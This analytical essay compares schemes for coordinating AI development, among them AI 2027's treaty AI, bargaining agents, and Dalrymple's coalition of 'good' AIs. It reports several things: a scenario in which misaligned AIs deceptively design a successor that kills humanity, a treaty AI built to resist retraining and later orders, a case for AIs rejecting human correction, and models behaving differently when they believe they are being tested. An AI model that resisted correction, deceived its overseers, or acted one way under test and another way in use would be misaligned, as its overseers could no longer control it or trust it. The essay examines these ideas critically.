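Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime LessWrong writer, suggested that AIs might be able to combine their goals and become one agent, which people can't do. In 2019 he argued that this could let AIs coordinate far more easily than humans do.

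Suppose A and B are AIs on the brink of war. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and the fighting would destroy a fifth of their combined resources. A can therefore expect 48 per cent of the present total from fighting, and B 32 per cent. If they instead build a successor that devotes 60 per cent of their resources to A's goal and 40 per cent to B's, both do better than they would by fighting. Each can inspect the successor while they build it, and they can hand over their resources a little at a time, so neither has to trust the other very much.

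A natural way to combine the two goals is to give the successor a weighted sum of them, with a weight of 0.6 on A's and 0.4 on B's. If each goal has logarithmically diminishing returns, the sum is highest when the successor splits the resources 60 to 40. If returns don't diminish, the sum is highest when all the resources go to A's goal, so B would refuse that deal and ask for fixed shares.

The merged agent has all the power of the AIs that formed it. If every powerful AI joined, the world would have a singleton, reached by negotiation instead of conquest, and the objection to concentrated power would apply in full. The objection to narrow goals would also apply, because two AIs that both ignore friendship would merge into one that ignores it.

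The terms would also depend on each side's chance of winning a war. An AI that spoke for humanity but had only a 5 per cent chance of winning could expect 4 per cent of the total from war, and its rival 76 per cent. They would bargain over the remaining 20 per cent, so humanity's AI would end up with between 4 and 24 per cent. Four per cent of the solar system might be plenty for people to live on, but they would get it only if some powerful AI cared about them enough to bargain for it.

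### A treaty that nobody can override

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes in detail how AI could guarantee a treaty. The United States and China each have a superintelligence, and neither country trusts the other. In the more hopeful of two endings, the two AIs jointly design a new one, Consensus-1, whose main purpose is to enforce the treaty. This purpose takes precedence over any later order and any attempt to retrain it. The countries replace their old chips at the same pace, so that neither gains an advantage during the switch, until no AI is left that could break the agreement.

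The darker ending has a similar treaty AI. After spending 2028 building weapons and robots, both countries agree to replace their AIs with Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both nations flourish. America swaps its chips in a ceremony under international monitoring. But the AIs that designed Consensus-1 were misaligned, and they built it as a compromise between their own goals. Consensus-1 "has no rival", and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The story makes clear that a treaty AI can't supply alignment that its designers lack, and that inspectors who watch chips being swapped may learn nothing about the goals of the AI running on them, though it isn't evidence of how likely such an outcome is.

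Even the hopeful version is close to a singleton, because an AI that takes precedence over every later order can prevent threats to its own position, which is part of Bostrom's definition. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* discusses a Consensus-1 that is openly an "Earth-ruling superintelligence". It stops one AI from using more than 25 per cent of the resources in space and another from using more than 50, leaves the rest to human arrangements such as companies and markets, and sends robot police after violators. Such an AI is a government, and Schmachtenberger's complaint about a single point of failure seems right.

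A more limited design could avoid some of this. The treaty would do little if either country could switch Consensus-1 off alone, but requiring both to agree would keep either from cheating and still let people correct a mistake. That wouldn't protect other countries if Washington and Beijing decided to use the machine against them. An expiry date is another option, but both sides would start preparing to race as it approached.

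Kokotajlo's team now recommends a slower approach. In its 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise, the two countries make a verified deal to prevent runaway self-improvement. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade spent solving alignment, spreading power widely and keeping the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would advance slowly, and that Kokotajlo wants them to be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work.

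### Putting a price on harm

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier proposes a system without a central AI. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a factory and its neighbours could settle a dispute over smoke by themselves if bargaining were cheap and easy. They usually can't, because finding everyone affected, negotiating and enforcing the deal costs more than the deal is worth. Krier thinks personal AI agents could cut those costs to almost nothing.

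Suppose cutting through a residential street saves a delivery truck $6. If forty households each want ten cents for the fumes, the truck's agent pays $4 and the truck drives through. If one household has a child with asthma and wants $5 instead, the total rises to $8.90 and the truck goes another way. When a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop the price at once.

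Agents learn people's preferences from conversation and experience, and those preferences determine prices and payments. Agents could also hold money in escrow and keep track of who has cheated, but Krier leaves the final enforcement to courts. In the laboratory example, if a racer had to compensate its rival for the two points the rival loses, racing would leave it a point worse off and the trap would disappear. That works for two companies in one country, where a court can collect the money, but not yet for two countries, as Krier more or less accepts. He hopes that agents might one day help with disputes between states, and he expects public prices and automatic audits to make breaking a promise more damaging for a ruler, though a ruler with an army can usually withstand some embarrassment.

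Schmachtenberger's fear of a central system has little force against many personal agents under ordinary courts, but his point that powerful groups bend the rules is a stronger objection. Suppose a factory would pay up to $1 million to release more smoke. Ten thousand well-off residents might want $500 each, or $5 million in total, and would keep the smoke away. Ten thousand poor residents might accept $50 each, or $500,000 in total, although the smoke would harm their lungs just as much. Krier discusses this problem and suggests publicly funded agents for people who can't afford one, and equal votes instead of payments for some decisions about a community. Agents would also help poor residents to organise, which at present they often can't. These measures would make the bargaining fairer, but even with a good agent, a poor resident would have more reason than a rich one to accept $50.

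Krier also worries about holdouts. If a developer needs every homeowner's consent, one of them can demand a fortune. He proposes that homeowners privately state the least they would take, and that software combine the answers into a single offer. He says homeowners would then do best to answer honestly, because everyone would receive the same price and an exaggerated claim might prevent the deal. But if the price has to satisfy everybody, an owner can still gain by exaggerating. Suppose three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the developer would pay $120,000 in all. Honest answers produce a price of $30,000 each. If the third owner claims to need $40,000, the deal still goes through and the owner makes $10,000 more. Krier would also tax people on the prices they name, which would discourage absurd claims, but at 1 per cent a year the tax on the extra $10,000 would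 be only $100 annually.

The agents also have to be loyal. Obadia (2026), in a research plan for ARIA, a British government funding agency, imagines them as people's "faithful representatives". Krier expects users to abandon disloyal agents, but a user may never notice an agent that always gets a slightly worse deal than it could. According to the economics chapter *The Coasean Singularity?*, much depends on whether agents work inside one company's platform or across several. A marketplace's own agent might well steer its user towards that marketplace's products.

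Easier bargaining may not always be an improvement, either. A reader replied to Krier that the effort a person puts into something can be a useful signal of how much they want it. Now that AI can write a tailored job application in seconds, employers get many more of them and find it harder to tell who is serious.

Prices also cover only the harms that somebody knows about. In 1930 no agent would have asked for a fee to protect the ozone layer. Krier says his system can't deal with a discovery that would let one person destroy civilisation, because somebody who wants to release a plague has no interest in bargaining. He leaves that danger to the state. His proposal could therefore free people from many smaller traps, but it would leave largely unchanged the arms race and the threat from the kind of weapon Bostrom calls a black ball.

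### The super negotiator

Joe Edelman comes from the objectors' own circle. He joined Game B near its start in 2013 and co-founded, with Harris and others, what became the Center for Humane Technology. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that aligning an AI with a company achieves little if the company's goals conflict with what people value. It proposes aligning AI and institutions together, using "thick models of value", which record why something matters to a person as well as what the person chose. A record of clicks on videos, for example, doesn't show whether someone clicked out of interest or addiction.

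They describe one working method. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would consider. Some people began by quoting the Bible and ended up discussing whether she could consult someone with more life experience. Participants then judge which considerations are wiser in which situations. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is impressive for such a subject, though participants were only advising a chatbot and had little to lose.

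In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, Edelman described the super negotiator to Rutt. It would interview the parties to a divorce, lawsuit or war, along with suppliers, neighbours and others with a stake in the outcome, and search for terms nobody had thought of. He believes most negotiators stop searching far too soon. For example, a company hires someone for whichever post is open without checking where in the company their skills would be most useful.

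The super negotiator takes interviews as input and proposes a contract, which the parties can reject. If they accept it, courts or other outside institutions enforce it. This makes the super negotiator much less dangerous than Consensus-1, but also much less able to stop an arms race. Edelman and colleagues hope to make agreements more trustworthy by having AI agents tell each other what they value and which norms they will follow, instead of revealing their code. They list false claims by agents to have principles as an unsolved problem. An agent that reads only a description of another agent has less protection against such claims than one that reads its code.

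Rutt pressed the same point, predicting that a holiday tenant's agent would lie to a landlord's agent to get the booking. Edelman answered with the example of an event venue whose owner cares about sustainable farming and gives a discount to a group with a long record of teaching it. A rival group could invent such a record, but Edelman thought the arrangement would often work anyway. Rutt insisted that reputations and networks of people who vouch for each other were necessary. Edelman agreed and said many other researchers were already working on them, so his group could concentrate on finding deals that benefit both sides.

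They differed more over Moloch. Rutt's example was breakfast cereal, which began as a health food. One company found that adding sugar made children pester their parents for its brand, and the others had to follow. Edelman replied that Moloch is in a way a ghost. He said the cereal market looks successful because it records what people buy, not what they want from life, and that a mechanism that captured their values would count the obesity and tooth decay as failures. Rutt pointed out that an executive could add sugar, watch the share price rise for two quarters and retire rich. Edelman said he would also replace the investors' market with one that served what shareholders care about as human beings.

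He seems right about cereal, which many people regret buying. But some traps remain even when everyone understands everyone else's values perfectly. The points in the laboratory example can stand for whatever each laboratory truly cares about, and a laboratory still gains a point by racing.

Edelman's other invention, a market intermediary, has some power to enforce its terms because it can withhold money. It would bundle, say, 10,000 people who use an AI system for learning, and pay the system's maker more if they learned and less if they didn't. But if each user paid $20 a month, their payments would total $2.4 million a year, which a company with billions in revenue could ignore. An intermediary big enough to change such a company's behaviour would itself be powerful.

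When Rutt asked Edelman what might go wrong, Edelman named concentrated power and said that intermediaries and super negotiators should perhaps be nonprofits open to audit. He also expected that if the idea succeeded, somebody would copy it without the safeguards. His group had perhaps seven to ten precautions in mind, but he didn't know whether they would work. His worry about copies is close to Schmachtenberger's argument about builders in a race, and admitting the problem doesn't solve it. Still, if people can stop using a corrupt negotiator, it is less dangerous than a corrupt Gardener.

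### How AI agents behave with each other

In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested whether current AI cooperates by having five copies of a language model share a simulated fishing lake. The lake held up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the agents left doubled every month up to that limit, so they could take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, or 10 each. If the stock fell below 5 tonnes, the fishery collapsed. The researchers tried 15 models in this and similar situations over 12 simulated months. Most failed to keep the resource going, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Letting the agents talk to one another helped a great deal, as did prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone caught as much as they did.

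Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, also in 2024, had agents decide how much to give one another, with each recipient getting twice what the donor gave up. The most successful agents passed their strategies on to a new generation. Groups of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned much more than groups of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which earned more than groups of OpenAI's GPT-4o. When agents could also spend resources to punish others, only the Claude groups did better as a result. Both studies used models that are now far out of date, so the exact scores matter less than how widely the models differed under the same rules.

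In 2025 Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner tried something closer to Tennenholtz's idea. They had language models write programs to play games against other programs whose code they could read. Some of the programs cooperated, and some were deceptive. So AI can write the kind of code that program equilibrium needs, but access to a rival's code doesn't always prevent deception.

More recently, the testing company Andon Labs found Claude ruthless in simulated businesses, while OpenAI's GPT models played fair. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the AI researcher David Dalrymple blamed a training method in which Anthropic tells the model that it is in a test where breaking the rules is fine. He thinks Claude learned that tests are games that don't count. If he is right, the simulation may be a poor guide to how Claude would treat a real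 competitor.

Outside the laboratory, people's AI agents could also find one another on Moltbook, a website that spread very fast early in 2026. Dalrymple recalls that many owners hoped their agents would trade and make money. They didn't, and many owners withdrew them. The agents had little worth exchanging and no dependable way to hold each other to a deal.

### A coalition of good machines

Dalrymple's own plans changed because he lost faith in agreements between governments. Until recently he directed ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, in which engineers keep a dangerous AI contained and release only its products, such as software, after checking a proof that they are safe. From 2022 to 2025 he assumed that every country and company with enough computing power would agree to use some such method, but he no longer thinks this is politically feasible.

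One reason is China's large project to make its own advanced chip-making machines. The project may fail, he argues, but its chance of success gives Chinese leaders a reason not to accept limits now. The other reason is that alignment seems to be going well, so governments worry less that their own AI will turn on them and relatively more that a rival will secretly break a deal. He still thinks the United States and China could agree to limit misuse, for example by not releasing the most capable models for anyone to download.

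He now expects dangerous AIs and good ones to exist side by side, and hopes the good ones will form a defensive coalition. "Every good AI is good in the same way", he says, so good AIs should cooperate more easily than rogue ones. They would use the programme's tools to prove claims to each other, for instance that a robot factory can make only protective masks and not drones. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* makes the related argument that countries could build up their defences more freely if they could prove that these were purely defensive.

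The coalition would make money by selling software and services, and spend part of its time on public goods such as operating systems that nobody can hack. Owners would let their agents join because membership would be profitable. Dalrymple wants between five and 31 centres of power in charge, because a dictatorship has too few and the United Nations has too many to agree on changes to the rules. Suppose each member has a 10 per cent chance of becoming corrupt. With one member in charge, the chance of disaster is also 10 per cent. With five, the chance that three or more become corrupt is under 1 per cent, and with 31 a corrupt majority would be almost impossible.

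That calculation assumes the failures are independent. If all the members learned their values from the same texts by the same method, one mistake could corrupt them all. Dalrymple therefore wants models from different companies, with instructions that draw on different cultures and religions. But he also relies on good AIs being alike enough to trust each other, and nobody knows whether they can be that similar without sharing a flaw.

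Dalrymple admits to "a bit of a gap" over how the coalition would start, and his best guess is something like a better organised Moltbook. The coalition would be at a disadvantage at first because it would deal too honestly. This is the trap in which scrupulous competitors lose, but Dalrymple answers that trustworthy partners are worth so much to one another that the coalition would eventually pull ahead. Trade among people gives his answer some support, though honest traders have usually relied on courts as well as reputations.

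Dalrymple accepts part of the metacrisis objections. He puts the chance of a catastrophe that dooms humanity below 5 per cent, but the chance of a somewhat dystopian concentration of power at 20 or 30 per cent. A stable coalition that could enforce worldwide rules would be a singleton, and people wouldn't be in charge of it. Dalrymple wants AIs to make their own moral judgments instead of learning to accept correction, and he thinks biological humans will inevitably lose all their power within about a century. He doesn't think this is necessarily bad, because he believes there are moral truths that wise machines will converge on. His main evidence is years of private conversations with AI models, and he warns that he can't pass that evidence on. Somebody who doubts that such truths exist, or that machines will find them, has little reason to share his optimism about the plan.

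Others think he gave up on governments too soon. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wants a halt, argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter countries that stayed out. That is a good answer while the coalition keeps its control, which the Chinese project threatens. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questions whether the obstacles are as great as people say, since four of the people apparently giving in to the race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity.

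Dalrymple conceded that a big enough warning could make a slowdown possible again. The escapes at OpenAI and the companies' calls to slow down came soon afterwards.

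## What the objectors propose instead, and whether it would hold

Schmachtenberger calls the future he hopes for the third attractor. An attractor is a state that a changing system tends to settle into. He thinks civilisation is heading towards either catastrophe or dystopia, and that people need to create a third state for it to settle into. He discussed the idea in *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* (2022), a conversation with the media channel Rebel Wisdom. In *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*, his admirer Benjamin Life describes the third attractor as a society that grows stronger under stress and spreads ability and wisdom widely, but adds that naming such a society does not bring it about.

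### People decide and machines help

Schmachtenberger gives a rough mechanism in his conversation with Hagens. He sees markets and democracies as systems of collective intelligence, or ways for many people to pool what they know and want. Each depends on the technology of its time, as democracy depended on the printing press. He thinks AI could support a wiser successor that could coordinate the whole world against disasters while keeping checks on anyone with power. He says people founding a democracy today wouldn't copy the design of 1776. They might vote from home, use cryptography to check where information came from, and have AI combine what everyone said.

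Schmachtenberger also hopes that AI could bring to larger groups some of the wisdom that societies lose as they grow, though he says explicitly that he means computing tools and not artificial general intelligence. In a small band, everybody knows everybody, so liars get caught and people suffer when a neighbour suffers. Strangers in a large society need general rules instead.

Suppose a country has to decide whether to allow a new pesticide. A million people could tell an AI, in their own words, what they hope or fear. The AI's summary might show that beekeepers in several regions report a harm that no official test covers. A few hundred citizens chosen by lot could then question experts, check the summary against the original answers, and vote. A court could suspend the decision if new evidence appeared. This process would ease Schmachtenberger's worry about incomplete lists of measures,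 because anyone could raise something that wasn't on the list, but it would still miss a harm that nobody had noticed.

Researchers have tried parts of this. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model to write statements on divisive subjects that small groups of British people could accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups became less divided. The Collective Intelligence Project, which develops new forms of governance, studies how to find out what overlapping groups of people value and how to redesign the institutions that build powerful technology. In 2023 it and Anthropic asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the results.

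Whoever writes the summary gains power over the decision, so a country would probably want several competing AIs to write it, with the original answers open to inspection. The more serious limitation is that these tools help people discover what they agree on, and Laboratories A and B already agree that 3 points each is better than 2. They race because neither can rely on the other, and a better summary of their wishes wouldn't change that.

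### A day when nobody gets ahead

Schmachtenberger's best example of people ending a race is the Sabbath. A trader who needs five days' earnings a week to live on can save one day's earnings by working six days, or two by working seven. Traders who work seven days save twice as fast and can buy land and tools that the others then have to rent. To keep up, everyone starts working seven days, and soon nobody has time for their children. The Sabbath requires everyone to rest on the same day, so nobody falls behind by resting.

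Schmachtenberger says the biblical death penalty for breaking the Sabbath sounds absurd until one sees its purpose. He argues that a community that took the law that seriously would never need to carry out the sentence. The day also gave people time to consider which goals were worth pursuing, and he thinks this is how religion was supposed to connect wisdom with law. When Hagens suggests that AI needs something like a Sabbath, Schmachtenberger answers that almost all law is about restraint.

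The Sabbath has lasted with much milder penalties. For centuries Jewish communities have kept it as minorities with no power to execute anybody. A baker who opened on Saturday would have lost his standing, and perhaps his customers. The community could enforce the rule by custom because neighbours could see an open shop and the baker depended on them.

Supermarkets in England had less to fear. The law banned most large shops from trading on Sundays, but the fines were small compared with a day's takings, and the courts had not yet settled whether the ban was valid. Some chains opened despite it, and just before Christmas 1991, Tesco, Sainsbury's and Asda joined them, opening many of their shops. In 1994 Parliament legalised limited Sunday trading. The rule had lasted for generations, but it failed once big competitors could afford to break it. An AI company resembles the supermarkets more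 than the baker, and a secret training run is much harder to detect than an open shop.

### A church and a machine at home

Hall thinks people wrongly assume that only the state or the market can govern AI. On The Jim Rutt Show, he proposes the commons, the older part of life that belongs to a community as a whole. He also calls it the church, by which he means any group whose shared practices orient its members towards something they value above themselves.

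Within such communities, each person would have their own AI, running on hardware in their possession and tied to them by biometrics. It would learn from its owner's private life. Hall expects this to make it more useful than a general model, so people would choose to pay for it. It would screen calls and messages the way a spam filter screens email. It would also have to coach its owner, because it can't align with a person's values until that person has worked them out. Fellow members would help by pointing out hypocrisy. Hall recalls a friend telling him and his partner, after their baptism, that they were living in sin. They agreed, and resolved to stay celibate until they had married properly.

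Hall argues that personal AI can keep up with the largest AI companies because copying a discovery costs perhaps a thousandth of what it cost to make. He mentions friends who had set up a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on their own powerful computer. His argument is supported by the fact that the best downloadable models are still only some months behind the leading ones. A lag of a few months hardly matters for screening calls, though fraudsters with the newest model would have an advantage. But cheap copies depend on somebody making the expensive discoveries, so the race to build the leading models would continue.

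An AI that answers only to its owner would also serve owners who want to do harm, including the few who, in Bostrom's argument, would destroy a city if it were easy. Hall expects the church to make people more virtuous, but someone planning to start a plague has no reason to join.

Hall said in early 2025 that a first product could be ready within a year. He thought that whether people would choose it over expediency and fear was a spiritual question. He hopes that the engineers who joined OpenAI to build something good will take their skills elsewhere. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that they have power, but they used it to get their chief executive reinstated.

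### Sixteen people and a cornfield

Landry disagrees with Hall about which machines should exist. In *Forrest Landry Part 1*, a conversation with Rutt, he says that narrow AI, which works in a single field such as medicine, has a lot of benefits. He thinks nobody should build general AI, and compares it to nuclear war, which can be won only by not playing. Since he regards even GPT-4, a language model from 2023, as general in one sense, his rule would probably forbid the machine that Hall wants in every home. According to *Governance with Forrest Landry*, Landry worked closely with Hall and Schmachtenberger in the Game B movement, where he focused on how groups make decisions.

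Landry wants to separate business from government, as many countries separate church and state, so that profit no longer dominates a community's choices. He has also designed a method for groups of up to about sixteen people, which he and Rutt discuss in *Forrest Landry on Small Group Method*. It combines consensus, leadership and voting. Consensus produces good decisions but takes a lot of talking. A leader can act quickly but may put private interests first. Voting splits a group into winners and losers and gives hidden power to whoever writes the ballot.

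Rutt's example is a farm that sixteen people run together. All sixteen must agree on who belongs to the group, what they value, who will manage the cornfield and what that job covers. The manager then decides alone where to plant. If the manager does badly, nine members can vote to cancel the job, and all sixteen must agree on what replaces it. The group's only other use of majority votes is to suspend a discussion for a while if people are getting angry.

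The method is clever because people who lose the vote to remove a manager still have a veto over what comes next. Removing a manager also leaves everyone with the problem of running the cornfield, so they are unlikely to do it lightly. But the method also makes bad rules hard to change. Rutt points out that if fifteen people want to shorten a waiting period and one doesn't, the period stays as it is.

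Consensus gets harder quickly as a group grows. Sixteen people form 120 pairs who may disagree, but 200 people form 19,900. The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 153 Forrest Landry on Small Group Method* (2022) mentions a layered design for communities of more than 200 and an "uncanny valley" between governing small groups and large ones. Landry says he developed the method because existing institutions can't handle problems that span many cultures and generations. Enforcing his proposed ban on general AI is such a problem, and sixteen people who govern a farm well still can't make a laboratory on another continent comply.

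### Warnings, lawsuits and whistleblowers

Harris proposes measures that existing governments could adopt. He begins with common knowledge of the danger, meaning everybody knows about it and knows that everybody else does too. This would help laboratories that prefer holding back together to winning recklessly but don't trust each other, as in the version of the laboratory example where a reckless win is worth only 2.5 points. It wouldn't persuade a laboratory that still thinks a reckless win is worth 4 points.

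Product liability would make companies pay for harm their AI causes, but it works best for harms they can afford to pay for. Suppose releasing a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. A company worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million, and it has far too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance might help, if any insurer would cover such a risk.

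Harris also wants to protect whistleblowers, who he says have forfeited millions of dollars in stock options to warn the public. Protecting them could make secret racing much riskier. If a hidden project employs 200 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87 per cent. If AI takes over most of the work and only 20 people remain, the chance falls to 18 per cent. The protection therefore helps most while laboratories still need large human staffs.

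Other steps on his list include restricting manipulative AI companions for children and campaigning against pervasive surveillance. He doesn't spell out an international agreement, but he offers three precedents: the nuclear test ban, the treaty that protected the ozone layer, and restraint over editing the genes of human embryos. He overstates the last when he says the United States and China coordinated to prevent such editing. Each country has its own restrictions, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited twins anyway, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for it.

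### The need for an enforcer

Rationalists can answer all these proposals with one argument. Actors who hold back lose to those who don't, so a rule of restraint survives only if somebody can punish anyone who breaks it, including the strongest actor. An agency that could do this everywhere would be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, even if it weren't a machine. The objectors would then be replacing the Gardener with a slower and less capable one.

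Schmachtenberger himself gives some of the best evidence for this. He imagines a people who hunt buffalo but believe in the animal's spirit, and so refuse to castrate one and whip it to pull a plough. Their neighbours do it, grow far more food and survive the bad years. He also says that China's takeover of Tibet did not show that Tibetan culture had given its people worse lives. Once a technology brings an advantage, competitors have to use it or something comparable.

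Hagens presses Schmachtenberger on this throughout their conversation. He suggests that any small group with narrow goals would have outcompeted the wise ones. Schmachtenberger replies that this happens only above a certain threshold, because several tribes with a shared law can restrain a few offenders. When Hagens returns to the problem near the end, Schmachtenberger concedes that "it doesn't look good". His remaining hope is that enough people will recognise the danger and agree to slow down.

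Some people who try to fill in the details of the third attractor end up proposing a central authority, roughly as a rationalist would predict. The podcast *Metacrisis Solutions* proposes a "Meta Treaty" and, as the next stage, "one world government". An elected world government might be much better than an unelected machine, but it would still be a single point of failure, which Schmachtenberger set out to avoid.

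The rationalist argument is weaker when people want to enforce only one rule. Suppose ten countries trade with one another, and breaking an agreement gains a country one point. If each of the other nine then cuts off trade worth 0.2 points to the offender, it loses 1.8 points and ends up worse off, without any country ruling the others. But if only four of the nine are willing to give up the trade, the offender loses 0.8 points and still comes out ahead. Enforcement without a ruler therefore depends on how many countries will give up trade to punish an offender, and few can easily stop trading with the United States or China.

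### Refrigerators and bombs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had to enforce its limits on ozone-destroying gases, because any chemical company could have gained by selling them after its rivals stopped, and any country could have stayed out and attracted the industry. Members therefore agreed to restrict trade in the gases with countries that didn't join. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and help from a fund that has since approved about $4 billion. Governments reported what their industries produced, and scientists could check the totals by measuring the gases in the air.

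Every country eventually joined, and they have ended about 99 per cent of production and use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

Some producers still cheated. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012. Other researchers traced around half of the increase or more to eastern China, where investigators had found factories using the gas to make insulating foam because it was cheaper. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back. The agreement survived because the ozone layer could withstand several years of cheating, but a race to superintelligence might be over in that time.

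Restraint was also unusually cheap. The gases brought in only about 2 per cent of the revenue of DuPont, the largest producer, which could sell substitutes instead. The American government estimated that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated a benefit of about $1.4 trillion even if the United States acted alone. Restraint was therefore the better choice for the United States whatever other countries did, which means it wasn't in a prisoner's dilemma.

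Nuclear testing is closer to the AI race, because each side believed that testing made it stronger. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the air, under water and in space. Any of them could have cheated, but aircraft could collect the radioactive debris from a test, and satellites were soon able to detect the flash. The treaty had no fines, but if one country had broken it, the others would have resumed testing too, as the Americans had done in 1961, two weeks after the Soviet Union ended an informal pause.

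The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested in the atmosphere again after signing the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France and China, which hadn't signed, carried out about 70 more atmospheric tests between them. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but didn't end the arms race. It still allowed underground testing, partly because the two superpowers couldn't agree on inspections, and more than two-thirds of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after it.

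A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear tests. It isn't legally in force because nine countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. Its monitoring network of more than 300 stations is nevertheless largely complete, and it detected a North Korean explosion in 2006 equivalent to less than a thousand tonnes of TNT. The world averaged about forty tests a year before 1996, but only about ten declared tests took place in the next quarter of a century, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea. North Korea kept testing despite sanctions, which shows how hard it is to deter a government that badly wants the weapon.

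These agreements largely worked without a singleton, so the rationalist argument is wrong as a general rule. But they worked where people could detect cheating. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to work on such weapons. The West learned the scale of the programme only when scientists began to defect in 1989.

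AI falls somewhere between nuclear and biological weapons in how easily it can be inspected. A very large training run needs chips and electricity that inspectors can count. But the same data centre can serve customers or train a dangerous model, and neither use releases anything into the air that a foreign aircraft could collect. Better methods can also reduce the amount of hardware a dangerous model needs. AI companies expect to gain far more from winning than DuPont expected to gain from its gases, and they have no obvious substitute to sell. Landry's narrow AI might provide one, if governments would accept excellent medical and industrial systems in place of a machine that can do everything.

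### Fishers who watch each other

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom won a Nobel prize in economics for showing how people can manage shared resources without a distant state or private owners. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes Törbel, a Swiss village where a 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the common pasture than he could feed over the winter. Local officials kept half of the fines they levied, so they had a reason to look for extra cows.

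The fishers of Alanya in Turkey had an even cheaper method. About a hundred of them worked the coast, and some sites were much better than others. Each September they listed the sites and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one site east every day until January, then one site west every day after that, so everyone got a turn at the best sites. Anyone who took somebody else's site would be confronted by its rightful user, so the fishers didn't need to hire guards.

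Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, rules that users could help change, and monitors who answered to those users. Penalties started small and rose for repeat offenders. Larger systems were built in layers from smaller ones. She also described fisheries that failed, including others in Turkey.

In 1992 Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested some of this in laboratory games where eight players shared a resource. They found that the players needed enforcement but could provide it for one another. Players achieved about a fifth of the possible gain when they couldn't talk, and nearly three-quarters when they could talk before each round. Groups that could talk and chose to set up their own system of fines achieved about nine-tenths, even after paying for the fines.

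The leading AI laboratories are few enough to resemble the players in these games. They know each other and get news of each other from staff who move between them. Unlike a village, though, they can't easily keep newcomers out unless governments control the supply of chips. They also can't start with a small penalty and wait for a second offence if the first could be fatal. Ostrom's villagers bore most of the harm when their own pasture failed, but if a few laboratories wrote rules for themselves, billions of other people would share the danger without having a say.

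### What people could try now

Harris's domestic proposals are the closest to ready. Lawmakers already know how to write liability rules and protect whistleblowers. In 2024 the European Union extended product liability to software, and in 2025 California passed a law that protects some employees who report catastrophic risks from AI. Governments could measure the effect by counting whistleblower reports and liability claims. These measures would not stop a foreign laboratory, but they would make domestic promises easier to check.

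Landry specifies his method well enough for any sixteen people to adopt it, and researchers could compare their decisions with those of groups that simply vote. Engineers could build Hall's personal AI and find out whether its owners prefer it. Hall's church is harder to test, because he counts a group as a church only if it has truly become a whole, and he gives no clear way to tell beforehand which groups have.

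An international limit on large training runs also has specific terms, though most of them come from MIRI and the AI companies rather than the metacrisis thinkers. The United States and China could begin by counting chips in a few data centres on each side and testing whether inspectors notice deliberate violations. This trial would give better evidence of whether a limit would hold than further argument about human nature, and an early failure would do little harm.

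Schmachtenberger's global system is the least developed part of the proposal. He describes what it should achieve, and the experiments with AI and deliberation suggest how it might gather people's views. He doesn't say who could punish the United States or China for ignoring its decisions, or how everyone else could remove that enforcer if it became corrupt. A government can't try the third attractor until somebody answers both questions.
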